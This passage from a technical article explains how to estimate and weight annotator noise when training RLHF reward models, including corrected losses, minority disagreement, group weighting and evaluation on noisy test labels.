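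These guarantees are not enough for a reward model. Menon and colleagues assume a predictor flexible enough to fit each item separately, whereas a reward model gives each response one score that is used in every comparison. The size of the reward difference also matters. If an annotator's error rate f is 0.05 on short responses and 0.3 on long ones, ordinary training turns the same 90% preference into a reward difference of 1.82 for short responses and 0.66 for long ones. Reinforcement learning would then favour the better answer much more strongly when answers are short.

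*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) shows that even uniform noise can shrink a reward model's margins substantially with little effect on which responses it prefers. Wu randomly flipped labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, and trained reward models on the result. The average margin halved when 16% of labels were flipped for a model with 86 million parameters, and at 33% for one with 2 billion. At 10% flips, accuracy had fallen by only 0.9 percentage points.

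*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models* argues that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly, because any increasing transformation of the rewards leaves the best response unchanged. This holds when the reward model picks the best of several samples, but not for the standard RLHF objective, where the size of the reward matters.

In principle, the weighting can handle noise that varies between comparisons. Scott and Zhang point out that their theorem still applies if each label is treated as its own source, with a sample size of 1 and its own noise rate ρ. Each label's weight is then proportional to (1 − 2ρ)². But the trainer must know the noise rate for every item, which Scott and Zhang say is "rarely the case".

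In the table's example, each label from the less sensitive annotator is worth an average of 0.44 clean labels if the trainer knows both rates and weights the labels accordingly. With the right rates in the loss but equal weights, each is worth 0.37. Wrong weights therefore waste about a sixth of the data, which is a minor problem compared with the unlimited margins that a wrong rate in the loss can produce.

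### Learning a flip rate for each comparison

Wang and colleagues claim that their loss also handles noise that varies between comparisons, even with one setting for the whole dataset. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, instead estimate the probability that each comparison's label was flipped. Their method, FA-DPO, uses logistic regression on six features: the average and difference of the two responses' lengths, rewards, and log-probabilities under the language model. The estimated probability goes into the noisy-label likelihood, and training alternates between the logistic regression and the language model.

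To test it, Xu and colleagues adjusted a randomly initialised logistic model to produce the desired share of flips, scored each pair with it, and reversed the label of every pair that scored above 0.8. The table shows accuracy on clean test pairs after they flipped 40% of the training labels. The corrected loss is the version from *Provably Robust DPO*, which uses one flip rate for all pairs.

| Model and dataset | Ordinary DPO | Corrected loss | FA-DPO |
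|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, UltraFeedback | 51.9% | 47.7% | 70.8% |
| Pythia-1B, HH_Golden | 58.6% | 56.8% | 98.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, UltraFeedback | 65.0% | 64.0% | 78.9% |
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 62.1% | 63.1% | 78.5% |

The simulated noise suited FA-DPO unusually well. The flips followed a fixed rule, so every label for certain kinds of pairs was wrong, and other methods could not distinguish that rule from a real preference. FA-DPO modeled the flips with a rule of almost the right form, although in these tests it could use only the length features. Human errors are unlikely to be so regular. With no added flips, FA-DPO raised Pythia's accuracy on UltraFeedback from 68.2% to 73.1%, but its win rate against the starting model was 66.9%, compared with 67.0% for ordinary DPO.

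The reward difference is also a risky feature because a flip rate that rises as rewards get closer can produce the same labels as a lower β, and a lower β for everyone is equivalent to smaller rewards. Preference labels can't separate these explanations, so the trainer needs gold questions or expert labels to determine the reward scale.

### Where the errors fall

Whether errors on close pairs do more or less harm than random errors depends on how frequent they are. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) simulates labels that flip more often when margins are similar, and reports that its methods still perform well. Wu instead reversed all of the closest 30% of pairs in HH-RLHF, which nearly destroyed the reward signal, while reversing the clearest 30% left it largely intact. But an annotator who is better than chance never reverses more than half the labels on any kind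 of pair. Errors on close pairs usually make labels uninformative, whereas Wu's reversals taught the model a false pattern.

*Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) compares several patterns of error on simulated robots. A program judged pairs of movement sequences by their true reward, and the researchers flipped 10% to 40% of its labels. They trained the robots with RIME, a method that filters out or reverses labels that contradict its reward model.

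At 10% noise, flips that depended on features of the sequences did more harm than random flips in 83% of cases. Some of the worst results came from flipping the pairs that the reward model was least sure about. With 30% of labels flipped, a running robot earned 182 points under this pattern and 473 under random flips. Such errors are hard to catch because they don't contradict any confident prediction. The noisy-label likelihood discounts a label when it contradicts a confident prediction, so it probably has the same weakness.

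Errors on similar sequences were sometimes less harmful than random errors. With 40% of labels flipped, a walking robot earned 360 points when the flips fell on the most similar sequences and 120 when they were random. Li and colleagues suggest that these mistakes matter less because similar sequences have similar rewards. RIME was often not the best choice. On the running robot, it failed to come first in 94% of cases against methods that don't try to remove noise.

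Li and colleagues also had an AI model that can read images judge comparisons for a pole-balancing task. It got 45.8% of them wrong, mostly when the images were similar, but training on its labels still reached a score of −201, compared with −2,237 for random errors at the same rate. A larger model got only 7% wrong, but training on its labels reached −158, worse than the −22 for random errors at that rate. The team ran the larger models only once each, so the second result may be due to chance.

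### How consistency varies in human ratings

These experiments all used artificial errors. Ghafouri and colleagues instead studied real people's ratings of single items on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, people rated chatbot responses, and in PluriHarms they rated how harmful prompts were. Ghafouri and colleagues counted a pair of ratings as inconsistent if the same annotator scored two very similar items at least 15 points apart.

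| Dataset | Inconsistent pairs | Median annotator's rate | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 136 of 683 (19.9%) | 56.4% | 23.7 points |
| PluriHarms | 240 of 673 (35.7%) | 36.7% | 16.3 points |

The median of 56.4% for PRISM probably overstates inconsistency. It is close to the 54.9% that the paper reports for a much wider set of 43,933 pairs with similar prompts. That set seems to include different models' answers to the same prompt, and an annotator has good reason to score those answers differently.

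Annotators' inconsistency varied a lot with the request they were rating. In each of three pairs of PluriHarms prompts, the two prompts made the same request in different words. The share of annotators whose two ratings differed by more than 30 points was 5.0% for a question about Goldman Sachs executives, 22.2% for one about reverse-engineering software and 24.2% for one about overriding a nuclear reactor's controls. At least 90 of the same 100 people rated each pair. The Goldman Sachs share was lower partly because most people rated that question as almost harmless, which left little room for their ratings to differ.

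In PRISM, the researchers examined 44 cases where the same person had given very different scores to identical responses. They classified 25 as having no real basis for a preference, as with a routine greeting, and 14 as judgments formed on the spot, often on questions where several standards could apply.

#### Consistency and strictness

Ghafouri and colleagues also calculated an inconsistency ratio for the harm ratings. They took the variance of a person's ratings within one theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and divided it by the variance expected from a random set of that person's ratings. A ratio of 1 means the person's ratings vary as much within a theme as across themes.

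Annotators with higher ratios gave lower harm ratings on average, with a correlation of −0.65. This doesn't show that lenient annotators are careless, because a theme can contain both mild and severe prompts. Someone who notices the difference will get a higher ratio than someone who rates them all near 100.

Even so, filtering by this measure changes the result. The researchers repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and took the majority view on whether the prompt was harmful. They report that removing the less consistent annotators flipped the majority label for 18.6% of prompts. Their appendix counts 17 flipped prompts when only the more consistent half votes and 11 when only the less consistent half does. Together these make 28 of the 150 prompts in PluriHarms, so the 18.6% appears to combine both counts, and removing the less consistent half would flip about 11%.

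#### What predicts inconsistency

A statistical model of 2,216 ratios from 97 annotators included race, sex, age, education, income, politics, religion and psychological measures, and none had a clear effect. Harm theme accounted for about half of the variation (a variance of 0.036) and the annotator for about a ninth (0.008), with 0.026 left unexplained. Some of the theme effect must come from themes with more varied prompts, but these figures still suggest that one reliability score per person misses most of the relevant variation.

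All of this evidence comes from ratings. Comparisons may be more consistent, because annotators don't have to remember what a score of 70 meant last time. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether filtering or weighting annotators by consistency improves a reward model.

### Rates by topic or difficulty

The simplest response is to measure a separate noise rate for each annotator on each topic. The theory still applies unchanged, because each combination of annotator and topic can count as a source. But the estimates become less precise, since splitting 200 gold questions across four topics roughly doubles the width of the 95% interval for each rate.

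Estimating an annotator's error rate separately for each topic is worthwhile only if the rates differ enough. With n gold questions and two equally common topics, separate estimates are more accurate on average than a single estimate if the two rates differ by more than 2√(ρ(1 − ρ)/n). For ρ = 0.2 and 100 questions, that means a gap of more than 0.08, as with rates of 0.15 on code and 0.25 on medicine.

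An additive model needs far less data than estimating a separate error rate for each annotator on each topic. It sets the log-odds of an error to an annotator term plus a topic term, so every annotator's answers to gold questions help estimate the topic terms. For 100 annotators and eight topics, the trainer estimates 107 numbers instead of 800. The model doesn't capture an annotator's unusual skill at one topic, so specialists should get a separate rate for their own field.

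The same approach works for sensitivities. In their survey of RLHF, Liu and colleagues note that using one β per annotator is restrictive. They describe work that lets β vary by type of prompt and other work that predicts it from annotators' backgrounds. Varying β by type of prompt looks more promising, because annotators' traits explained little in PluriHarms.

Repeated comparisons can supply some of the data. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator, spread across types of content. In their example, five annotators label 2,000 items each at $0.50 per label, and repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. That gives 100 repeats per person, or 20 on each of five topics. If each person labels only 20 or 30 comparisons, the trainer can estimate error rates by topic for the whole pool but not for individuals.

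To check whether difficulty affects the error rate, the trainer can compare error rates on easy and hard gold questions, after allowing for sincere disagreement on the hard ones. Fifty questions of each kind are enough to detect a rise from 5% to 25%, but not a rise from 15% to 25%. A single ρ is adequate if the rate is roughly constant, but the sensitivity model fits better if the rate falls almost to zero on easy questions.

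The trainer also needs a measure of difficulty for ordinary comparisons. Response length is easy to use, and a flip model like the one in FA-DPO can combine it with an annotator term. The trainer could also use the margin from a reward model, provided that the model was not trained on the labels for that comparison, since it might have memorised them.

A project can also choose comparisons that people find easier. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models* proves that, under fairly general conditions, comparing responses to different prompts increases the average reward difference, which raises the share of correct labels. But for an annotator with β = 1, a label at a reward difference of 4 carries about a thirteenth as much Fisher information as one at 0.5. A pool of only easy pairs would therefore have few errors but still give poor estimates of the rewards.

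## When annotators disagree rather than err

A noise rate assumes that careful annotators would all give the same clean label, or at least draw it from the same probabilities. When annotators want different things from a response, each has their own clean label. If the trainer scores everyone against the majority's label, a minority annotator's honest answers count as errors, and the weighting then discards them.

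### A careful minority with zero weight

Suppose half the comparisons in a pool have a clear answer. On the other half, 70% of annotators prefer one kind of response and 30% prefer the other, and the same annotators are always in the minority. Every annotator also records the opposite of their preference by mistake on 10% of comparisons.

Annotators in the majority contradict the majority view only when they make a mistake, so their measured noise rate is 0.10. Annotators in the minority contradict it on 10% of the clear comparisons and on 90% of the divided ones, where they agree with it only by mistake. If clear and divided comparisons are equally common, their measured noise rate is 0.50. This gives them a reliability and a weight of 0, although they are as careful as everyone else.

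Weighting annotators by their noise rates makes the reward model worse than ordinary training would. On the divided comparisons, the true preference for the majority's answer is 0.70, and ordinary training learns 0.66. With the weights, only the majority annotators' labels count. Those annotators choose the majority's answer 90% of the time, and correcting for a noise rate of ρ = 0.10 turns that into (0.9 − 0.1)/0.8 = 1. The model therefore learns that everyone agrees, and the reward difference grows without limit when it should be 0.85.

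If the majority and minority disagree on a share s of comparisons, a minority annotator's measured noise rate is 0.10 + 0.8s. At s = 0.25 the rate is 0.30, and each of their labels gets a quarter of the weight of a majority annotator's label. Above s = 0.5 their measured rate is worse than chance. Estimating the rates from the labels alone doesn't help, because with many labels per comparison, expectation-maximization infers the clean labels from the majority and arrives at the same rates.

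### How much disagreement is substantive

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets with several annotators per pair. Annotators preferred opposite responses in about 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. These figures leave out pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference. The researchers read a sample of the disagreements and recorded their likely causes, sometimes several for one pair.

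| Likely cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Two different styles of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

They conclude that individual preferences cause most disagreements, and that factors such as length, complexity and unclear prompts influence more than 75% of them. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* cites these results as showing that annotation error explains fewer than 25% of disagreements. But the last row counts false or garbled responses, which one annotator may have noticed and another missed, and not misclicks, which leave no trace in the text. Almost any two responses differ in length or format, so someone looking for a sensible reason for a disagreement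 will usually find one, even if the real cause was a slip.

Slips could also produce much of the disagreement. If four annotators had the same preference on every pair and each slipped independently 10% of the time, they would disagree on 34% of pairs (1 − 0.9⁴ − 0.1⁴). MultiPref has four annotators per pair, so its 39% disagreement rate doesn't by itself show that their preferences differ.

Asking the annotators gives more direct evidence. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) studied language inference, where people judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Four annotators labelled 500 items on which earlier annotators had disagreed, and wrote a reason for each label. At least a month later, they judged all the reasons without being told who had written them, and accepted 88.6% of their own.

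Annotators gave the 500 items 878 different labels, 378 more than if each item had a single answer. Removing labels when the annotators who gave them no longer accepted any of their own reasons left 749, so by this test about a third of the surplus was error. Keeping only labels with a reason that most of the other annotators accepted left 642, which would make nearly two-thirds of the surplus error. The second test partly returns to the majority standard, since the other annotators may reject a sound minority reading. Preference judgments depend more on taste than language inference does, so error may well account for a smaller share of the surplus in preference labels.

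*Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how people read the responses they compared. Annotators who read less of a response didn't disagree more, which is weak evidence against skimming as a main cause of disagreement. Re-reading was associated with agreement, while long, looping reading paths were associated with disagreement.

### What one reward model learns from mixed groups

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the labels but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the annotator is. It proves that a Bradley-Terry model trained on data with hidden context ranks responses by their Borda count, the average probability that a response beats the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited data, a fully flexible model and equally frequent comparisons of all pairs.

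The Borda count does not account for how strongly people hold their preferences. For example, suppose an assistant advises students on college admissions, and most of its users come from high-income families. These users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students, so the reward model learns to penalise mentioning it, however much low-income users want the information.

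Suppose the information is worth −1 to the 80% of users with high incomes and +20 to the 20% with low incomes, and that everyone chooses what is better for them. The average value is +3.2, but 80% of the labels go against the information. If it were worth only +2 to low-income users, the average would be −0.4 and the labels would be identical. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from such comparisons, however many there are.

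A single reward model can also favour an answer that few people like much. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three equally large groups who judge summaries. One strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones, and the third slightly prefers medium ones. Long and short summaries each have an average reward of 1.33, against 1 for medium ones, but the medium summary wins 50.3% of comparisons with either and so has the highest Borda count. This could easily happen in practice, because length was the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets that Zhang and colleagues studied.

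The Borda winner need not be the majority's first choice. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), three of five people rank blue first, then red, then green, and the other two rank red first, then green, then blue. Red is the Borda winner, with 7 pairwise votes to blue's 6. However, *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a later result that RLHF does follow pairwise majorities if each comparison has a single labeller.

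Siththaranjan and colleagues also offer a way to detect hidden context. Their reward model predicts a distribution of rewards for each response, and r² is the share of the variation in reward that comes from differences between responses. On Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, one version had an r² of 0.89 for comparisons judged on helpfulness, 0.77 for those judged on harmlessness and 0.53 for the two combined. A low r² is a reason to check the data for mixed instructions or groups of annotators with different preferences. It doesn't prove that annotators disagree, because one person's inconsistent choices can also lower r².

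### What the reward model should estimate

In their survey of RLHF, Liu and colleagues argue that the main statistical challenge is deciding what to estimate. The options include one summary for everyone, the distribution of preferences in the population, and a separate reward for each group or person.

#### One summary for everyone

A single reward function can be useful even if it matches nobody's preferences exactly. Shirali and colleagues note that a developer needs a single policy when it can't tell users apart, and may want one when a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste. They propose targeting the average reward across user types.

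They prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums of the groups' rewards give a well-defined answer. Adding a constant to all of one group's rewards doesn't change that group's choices, so it shouldn't change the result. Suppose group 1 gives two responses rewards of 2 and 0, and group 2 gives them 0 and 1. Under a rule that maximises the reward of the worst-off group, the responses tie. Adding 5 to both of group 1's rewards makes the second response win, while adding 5 to both of group 2's instead makes the first win. The average favours the first response in all three cases.

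*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) places labelling tasks on a spectrum of subjectivity. It recommends that projects resolve disagreement caused by mistakes or unclear instructions, but record disagreement that comes from people's beliefs and experiences. By this standard, assuming that each item has one correct label is reasonable for checking arithmetic but not for judging tone.

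#### The distribution of preferences

*Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that an automated judge should predict what share of a population would prefer each response, because a majority label leaves out minority views. The judge's reward is 1 − (p − y)², where p is its predicted probability and y is one person's choice, coded as 0 or 1. The expected reward is highest when p equals the true share, so one label per comparison is enough to train the judge.

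A judge trained on 50,000 pairs with one label each made predictions with a mean squared error of 0.076, compared with 0.097 for a judge trained on 5,000 pairs with ten labels each. The two judges also differed in training method. The labels came from an AI model playing random personas, so the result may not carry over to people.

The ordinary reward-model loss also fits the share of people who prefer each response, if the trainer keeps the individual labels. But a reward margin near zero can mean either that people are indifferent or that they are split. Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models could identify the pairs on which annotators strongly disagreed. On a measure where 0.5 is chance, ordinary models scored 0.44 to 0.49. Models that predicted a mean and a variance for each reward scored 0.58 to 0.62 and predicted preferences about as accurately as the ordinary models.

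#### Separate or personalised rewards

*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question on which 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other. Always giving the more popular answer disappoints 49% of users every time, while giving each answer as often as people prefer it disappoints everyone about half the time. A model personalised to the user can do better than either. In the 70–30 example, a single policy gives people the answer they prefer in 85% of cases, and a personalised one could do so in all of them.

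One method learns a set of reward features from everyone's labels. For a new user, it learns only how much weight that person gives to each feature, which takes few examples. If people mostly agree, this larger model may need more data than a single shared reward model to reach the same accuracy.

Their theory also favours a different kind of dataset from the one noise weighting needs. For a single fixed model, the gap between training loss and true loss depends on (W/n + B)/m, where m is the number of annotators, n is the number of labels from each, W is the variation within a person and B is the variation between people. For a fixed budget of mn labels, this is smallest when each label comes from a different person. But one label is not enough to estimate an annotator's noise rate, so a project that wants broad coverage of people's preferences may have to use one noise rate for a whole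 group.

### Tests that separate slips from dissent

Several tests can measure errors without penalising annotators who disagree with the majority. The table gives the noise rates each method would estimate in the 70–30 example, given enough data.

| Method | Majority annotator | Minority annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with the majority label | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Average agreement with the whole pool | 0.13 | 0.34 |
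| Repeated comparisons | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Agreement within the annotator's own group | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Gold questions from the clear half | 0.10 | 0.10 |

When shown the same comparison twice, both kinds of annotator give the same answer 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), which implies ρ = 0.10. But an estimate based on repeated comparisons still excludes consistent mistakes, such as the misreading of "helpful" that Ghafouri and colleagues describe, and includes weak preferences as if they were slips.

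*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) assumes that each group has its own correct label for every item, and that an annotator either gives that label or answers carelessly. In simulations with a 20% minority, its estimates of annotators' competence correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for a similar model that assumes one correct label for everyone.

The method needs more labels per item when the minority group is smaller. With five labels per item, it found the correct minority label 92% of the time when the minority was 30% of the pool, but it would need more than 15 to be as accurate for a 10% minority. On real data, it helped models predict judgments of politeness but made no significant difference for offensiveness. Ivey and colleagues note that demographic groups explain little of the variation in some datasets. The method can also mistake a shared error for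 disagreement, for example if one vendor's team received the wrong instructions.

Agreement between pairs of annotators can reveal unlabelled groups. If two annotators are each right more often than chance, independent errors can't bring their agreement rate below 50%. In the example, a majority and a minority annotator agree on only 18% of the divided comparisons, so independent errors can't explain the disagreement. The trainer has to choose the comparisons by topic or response style, because choosing those with the most disagreement would lower the agreement rate even if every disagreement were an error.

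Asking annotators to review and explain their labels can help separate errors from disagreement. An annotator who made a mistake will often reject the label on seeing it again, while one who disagrees can defend it. The method of Weber-Genzel and colleagues took each annotator about 41 hours for 500 items, or about five minutes per item, so it suits a sample better than a whole dataset. People may also defend a careless choice by inventing a reason afterwards. Annotators who judge their own reasons miss errors they still believe in, and those who judge other people's reasons can reject legitimate minority views.

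A gold question should have an answer the project can justify without appealing to what most people like. For example, one response might contain a false date or ignore an explicit instruction. An annotator who sincerely prefers the response with the false date is still wrong for the project's purposes. Before using a question, the trainer should check that careful members of every known group give the same answer.

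Questions with clear answers measure careless errors only on comparisons of that kind. The trainer has to assume that annotators are equally careful on comparisons that divide them, and can check this by showing them the same comparisons again. Deciding which answers count as defensible can also reintroduce the majority's taste, especially in questions about tone or refusals.

Gold questions and repeated items are the best pair of checks, because gold questions reveal consistent misunderstandings and repeated items reveal carelessness on contested material. If an annotator does well on repeated items but badly on gold questions, the instructions are a more likely cause than inattention.

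### Weighting slips and choosing group shares

If the noise rates measure only slips, the trainer can use the corrected loss as before. In the 70–30 example, every annotator has ρ = 0.10, so every label gets the same weight. The model then learns the true share, 0.70, on the divided comparisons.

Slip rates can still change how much each group's preferences count if they differ between groups. Suppose the minority annotators slip on 25% of comparisons, perhaps because they are working in a second language. Each of their labels is worth 0.25 clean labels, compared with 0.64 for the majority's. The weights n(1 − 2ρ)² then cut the minority's share of the total from 30% to 14%, and the learned preference for the majority's answer rises from 0.70 to 0.86. The noisy-label likelihood has the same problem and gives about 0.89. Both methods assume that everyone's labels estimate the same quantity,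 so they give more weight to the less noisy labels.

The remedy is to set the weights in two steps. The trainer first gives each group g a fixed share s_g of the total weight, and then divides that share among the group's members by sample size and slip rate:

wᵢ = s_g × nᵢ(1 − 2ρᵢ)² / Σⱼ nⱼ(1 − 2ρⱼ)²,

where the sum covers the annotators in group g. With shares of 0.70 and 0.30 and the corrected loss, the learned preference returns to 0.70. The price is some precision. For 10,000 labels, the effective clean sample size falls from 5,230 to about 4,360, which the project can make up by collecting more labels from the minority.

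If the target is the average reward, the trainer can instead train a reward model for each group and average the outputs. Slips still need correcting, because they shrink a group's reward differences and so its influence on the average. Without correction, a preference of 0.9 becomes a reward difference of 1.52 in a group that slips 10% of the time, but only 0.85 in one that slips 25%. Shirali and colleagues prove that nobody can learn the average reward from anonymous labels, so this approach also requires knowing which labels come from the same person or group.

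Measuring noise cannot determine the shares s_g. A project might match them to its expected users, give every group the same share, or give more to the people whom an answer affects most, such as the low-income students in the Pell Grant example. Shirali and colleagues argue that counting people unequally needs a strong justification. Leaving the shares unset is also a choice, because they then depend on whom the project recruited and how many comparisons each person labelled.

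## Training the weighted model and testing whether weighting helped

Nobody appears to have published a test of Scott and Zhang's weights on a reward model, so a project that uses them has to check for itself that they help. A short calculation shows in advance how much they could. When comparisons are nearly even and only the ranking matters, the best weights multiply the effective clean sample size of ordinary training by

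1 + (s/m)²,

where m is the mean reliability over all labels and s is its standard deviation. If equal numbers of labels come from annotators with noise rates of 0.05, 0.15, 0.25 and 0.35, the factor is 1.14, so perfect weights would help about as much as collecting 14% more labels. For the earlier pool of annotators A, B and C (ρ = 0.10, 0.30 and 0.45), it is 1.71. A project whose factor is close to 1 can correct for one shared noise rate and leave the weights equal.

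### Preparing the data and the weights

The trainer first splits the data by prompt, so that all comparisons on the same prompt stay together. If one label on a pair went into training and another into the test set, a model that had memorised the pair would look accurate. The trainer uses most prompts for training, a small set to decide when to stop, and the rest for testing. Gold questions used to determine the weights should stay out of the test set, because their answers have already influenced the model.

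Next, the trainer calculates (1 − 2ρ)² for each annotator from the shrunken noise rates and divides it by its average over all labels, so that the average weight is 1. In the example, each of A's labels gets a weight of 6.6, each of B's 1.7 and each of C's 0.1. Multiplying each annotator's average loss by n(1 − 2ρ)² is equivalent, because summing the loss over an annotator's n labels already multiplies the average by n.

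A weight of 6.6 relies heavily on one estimate and magnifies A's personal tastes. If the estimates are right, capping the weight at 3 reduces the pool's value from the equivalent of 3,080 clean labels to about 2,740. That is a small loss in exchange for protection against a lucky test score. With the noisy-label likelihood, the trainer omits the weights, except for any that set the shares of different groups.

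### Weighted loss or weighted sampling

A trainer can use a label's weight to scale its loss or to set how often it is sampled. Scaling the loss is better for a short training run. In 32,000 random draws, weighted sampling would show each of A's labels between six and seven times on average, which makes memorisation more likely, and would never show about 90% of C's. When one of C's labels was drawn, the corrected loss would amplify it tenfold, without a small loss weight to offset this.

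Thinning the pool once is worse. If the trainer keeps all of A's labels, a quarter of B's and one in 64 of C's, then gives them equal weight in the corrected loss, the remaining labels are worth only about 460 clean ones. A project that wants to leave data out would waste far less by dropping C entirely and weighting A and B.

### The learning rate and runaway rewards

If the weights in the example were not divided by the average, plain gradient descent would take steps about a tenth as large. AdamW, a common optimiser for language models, divides each step by the recent size of the gradients, so multiplying the whole loss by a constant changes little. Wang and colleagues multiplied their noisy-label loss by a constant chosen to restore the largest possible gradient to 1. The constant is about 18 at their recommended setting. The average win rate rose from 79.4% to 79.9% with Llama and fell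 from 70.1% to 69.6% with Qwen.

The learning rate still needs tuning because the gradients are noisier. At the start of training, a batch of 128 labels from the example pool is equivalent to only about 12 clean ones. A larger batch or a lower learning rate compensates for the noise, and each method in a comparison should get its own hyperparameter search.

The shape of the weight distribution can matter more than its average. Huang and colleagues tried several ways of scaling weights based on agreement between reliable annotators. Unscaled weights gave a length-adjusted win rate of 35.5%, no better than plain DPO, while their preferred scaling gave 38.3%. They suggest the unscaled weights were so small that they weakened the updates. But shifting the weights to average 1 gave only 36.4%, so their small size can't fully explain the difference.

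The trainer should watch for reward margins that keep growing, particularly with the corrected loss, which has no lower bound. Held-out labels show how large the margins should be. Suppose the model gives a group of held-out pairs margins of about 4, which corresponds to a clean preference of 98%. An annotator with ρ = 0.2 should then agree with the model on 0.6 × 0.98 + 0.2 = 79% of them. If the agreement is only 70%, the clean preference is nearer (0.70 − 0.2)/0.6 = 83%, and the margins should be about 1.6. In that case, the trainer can stop earlier, limit the margins or lower the assumed noise rate.

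### Whether the weights fade

Weights can lose their effect in a network large enough to fit all its training labels. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained a network to tell cats from dogs in small photographs, weighting one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected the share of images classified as dogs, but after 1,000 passes through the data, models with very different weights gave similar answers. Flipping 5% of the training labels didn't change this, because the network could fit the flipped labels too.

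The cause is the shape of the logistic loss. At a large margin Δ, the loss is close to e^(−Δ), so multiplying it by w is the same as lowering the margin by log w. A weight of 64 lowers the margin by 4.2, which is a big change when typical margins are 2 but negligible once they have grown to 100. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, prove for linear models that if the model can fit every label, the weights change how fast training approaches its final solution but not the solution itself. If the model can't fit every label, the weights do affect the solution.

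*Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) replaced the loss's exponential tail with one that falls more slowly. The weights then kept their effect, and accuracy was up to 9% higher than with the weighted standard loss. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, penalising large network weights preserved part of the weighting's effect, while dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not. Leaving out examples from one class also had a lasting effect, but repeating examples would not, since that is the same as giving their labels larger weights.

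The fading of the weights' effect is unlikely to matter for a reward model trained for one pass. Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to recognise paraphrases, and the effect of the more extreme weights took over 100 passes to settle. People usually fine-tune BERT for three or four. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*. They learned a weight for each comparison, then trained reward models with up to 7 billion parameters for a single weighted pass. The weights lowered the loss on held-out comparisons at every model size.

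Pools with several labels per pair have further protection. If two annotators disagree about a pair, no reward model can fit both labels, so their weights continue to matter. With one label per pair and many passes over the data, the lasting effect of the weights depends on the loss. The noisy-label likelihood keeps the exponential tail, so differences between annotators fade once the model has memorised their labels. Under the weighted corrected loss, the pull of each label settles at ρ(1 − 2ρ), which is 0.08 for an annotator with ρ = 0.10 and 0.125 for one with ρ = 0.25. The weights still have an effect, but the less reliable annotator has more influence. Stopping training before the model memorises individual labels avoids both problems.

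### Accuracy on noisy test labels

Test labels contain flips too, and these hide part of any improvement. If the test annotators' errors are unrelated to the model's,

observed accuracy = ρ + (1 − 2ρ) × true accuracy,

where true accuracy is agreement with the clean labels. With ρ = 0.25, a perfect model scores 75%, and an observed 70% means a true accuracy of (0.70 − 0.25)/0.5 = 90%. Even the perfect score assumes that careful people would all agree. On close comparisons, no model can match every clean label.

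Even a perfect model can therefore score low on ordinary preference data. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) cites agreement rates of 60% to 70% from Anthropic and NVIDIA. If all the disagreement came from independent errors by equally reliable annotators, ρ would be between 0.18 and 0.28, and a perfect model would score between 72% and 82%.

Noisy test labels also make it harder to detect a difference between two models. Suppose the weighted model is truly two percentage points more accurate than the unweighted one, and they rank 10% of test pairs differently. With clean test labels, about 2,000 pairs give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With a noise rate of ρ = 0.25, the measured difference shrinks to one point, and the same chance of detection requires about 7,800 pairs.

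The adjusted figure depends on ρ. An observed accuracy of 70% adjusts to 90% if ρ is 0.25 but to 83% if ρ is 0.20. The order of two models on the same test set doesn't change, provided that both make errors unrelated to the annotators'. An observed accuracy above 1 − ρ suggests that the estimate of ρ is too high or that the model has learned mistakes the annotators share. Weighting the test labels with the same estimated rates as the training labels can also reward the model for copying an overrated annotator. The final comparison should therefore use expert labels or other trusted answers.

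Accuracy ignores the size of reward differences, so it is not enough on its own. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) took a true reward function and shrank the differences between responses' rewards without changing their order. A language model trained on this perfectly accurate reward did worse than language models trained on less accurate rewards. A project that corrects for noise partly to restore reward differences should also report calibration on clean labels and the quality of a language model trained with its reward model.

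### Comparisons that isolate the effect of weighting

A weighted model can beat ordinary training for reasons unrelated to which annotators made the errors. It may benefit from the corrected loss, from smaller updates or from the removal of some bad data. The next table lists the runs that separate these causes and gives, for each run, the theoretical value of the example pool for ranking near-even comparisons.

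| Training run | Worth in clean labels |
|---|---|
| Ordinary loss, equal weights | 1,805 |
| Corrected loss with one shared noise rate, equal weights | 1,805 |
| Corrected loss with individual noise rates, equal weights | 496 |
| Individual noise rates and weights | 3,080 |
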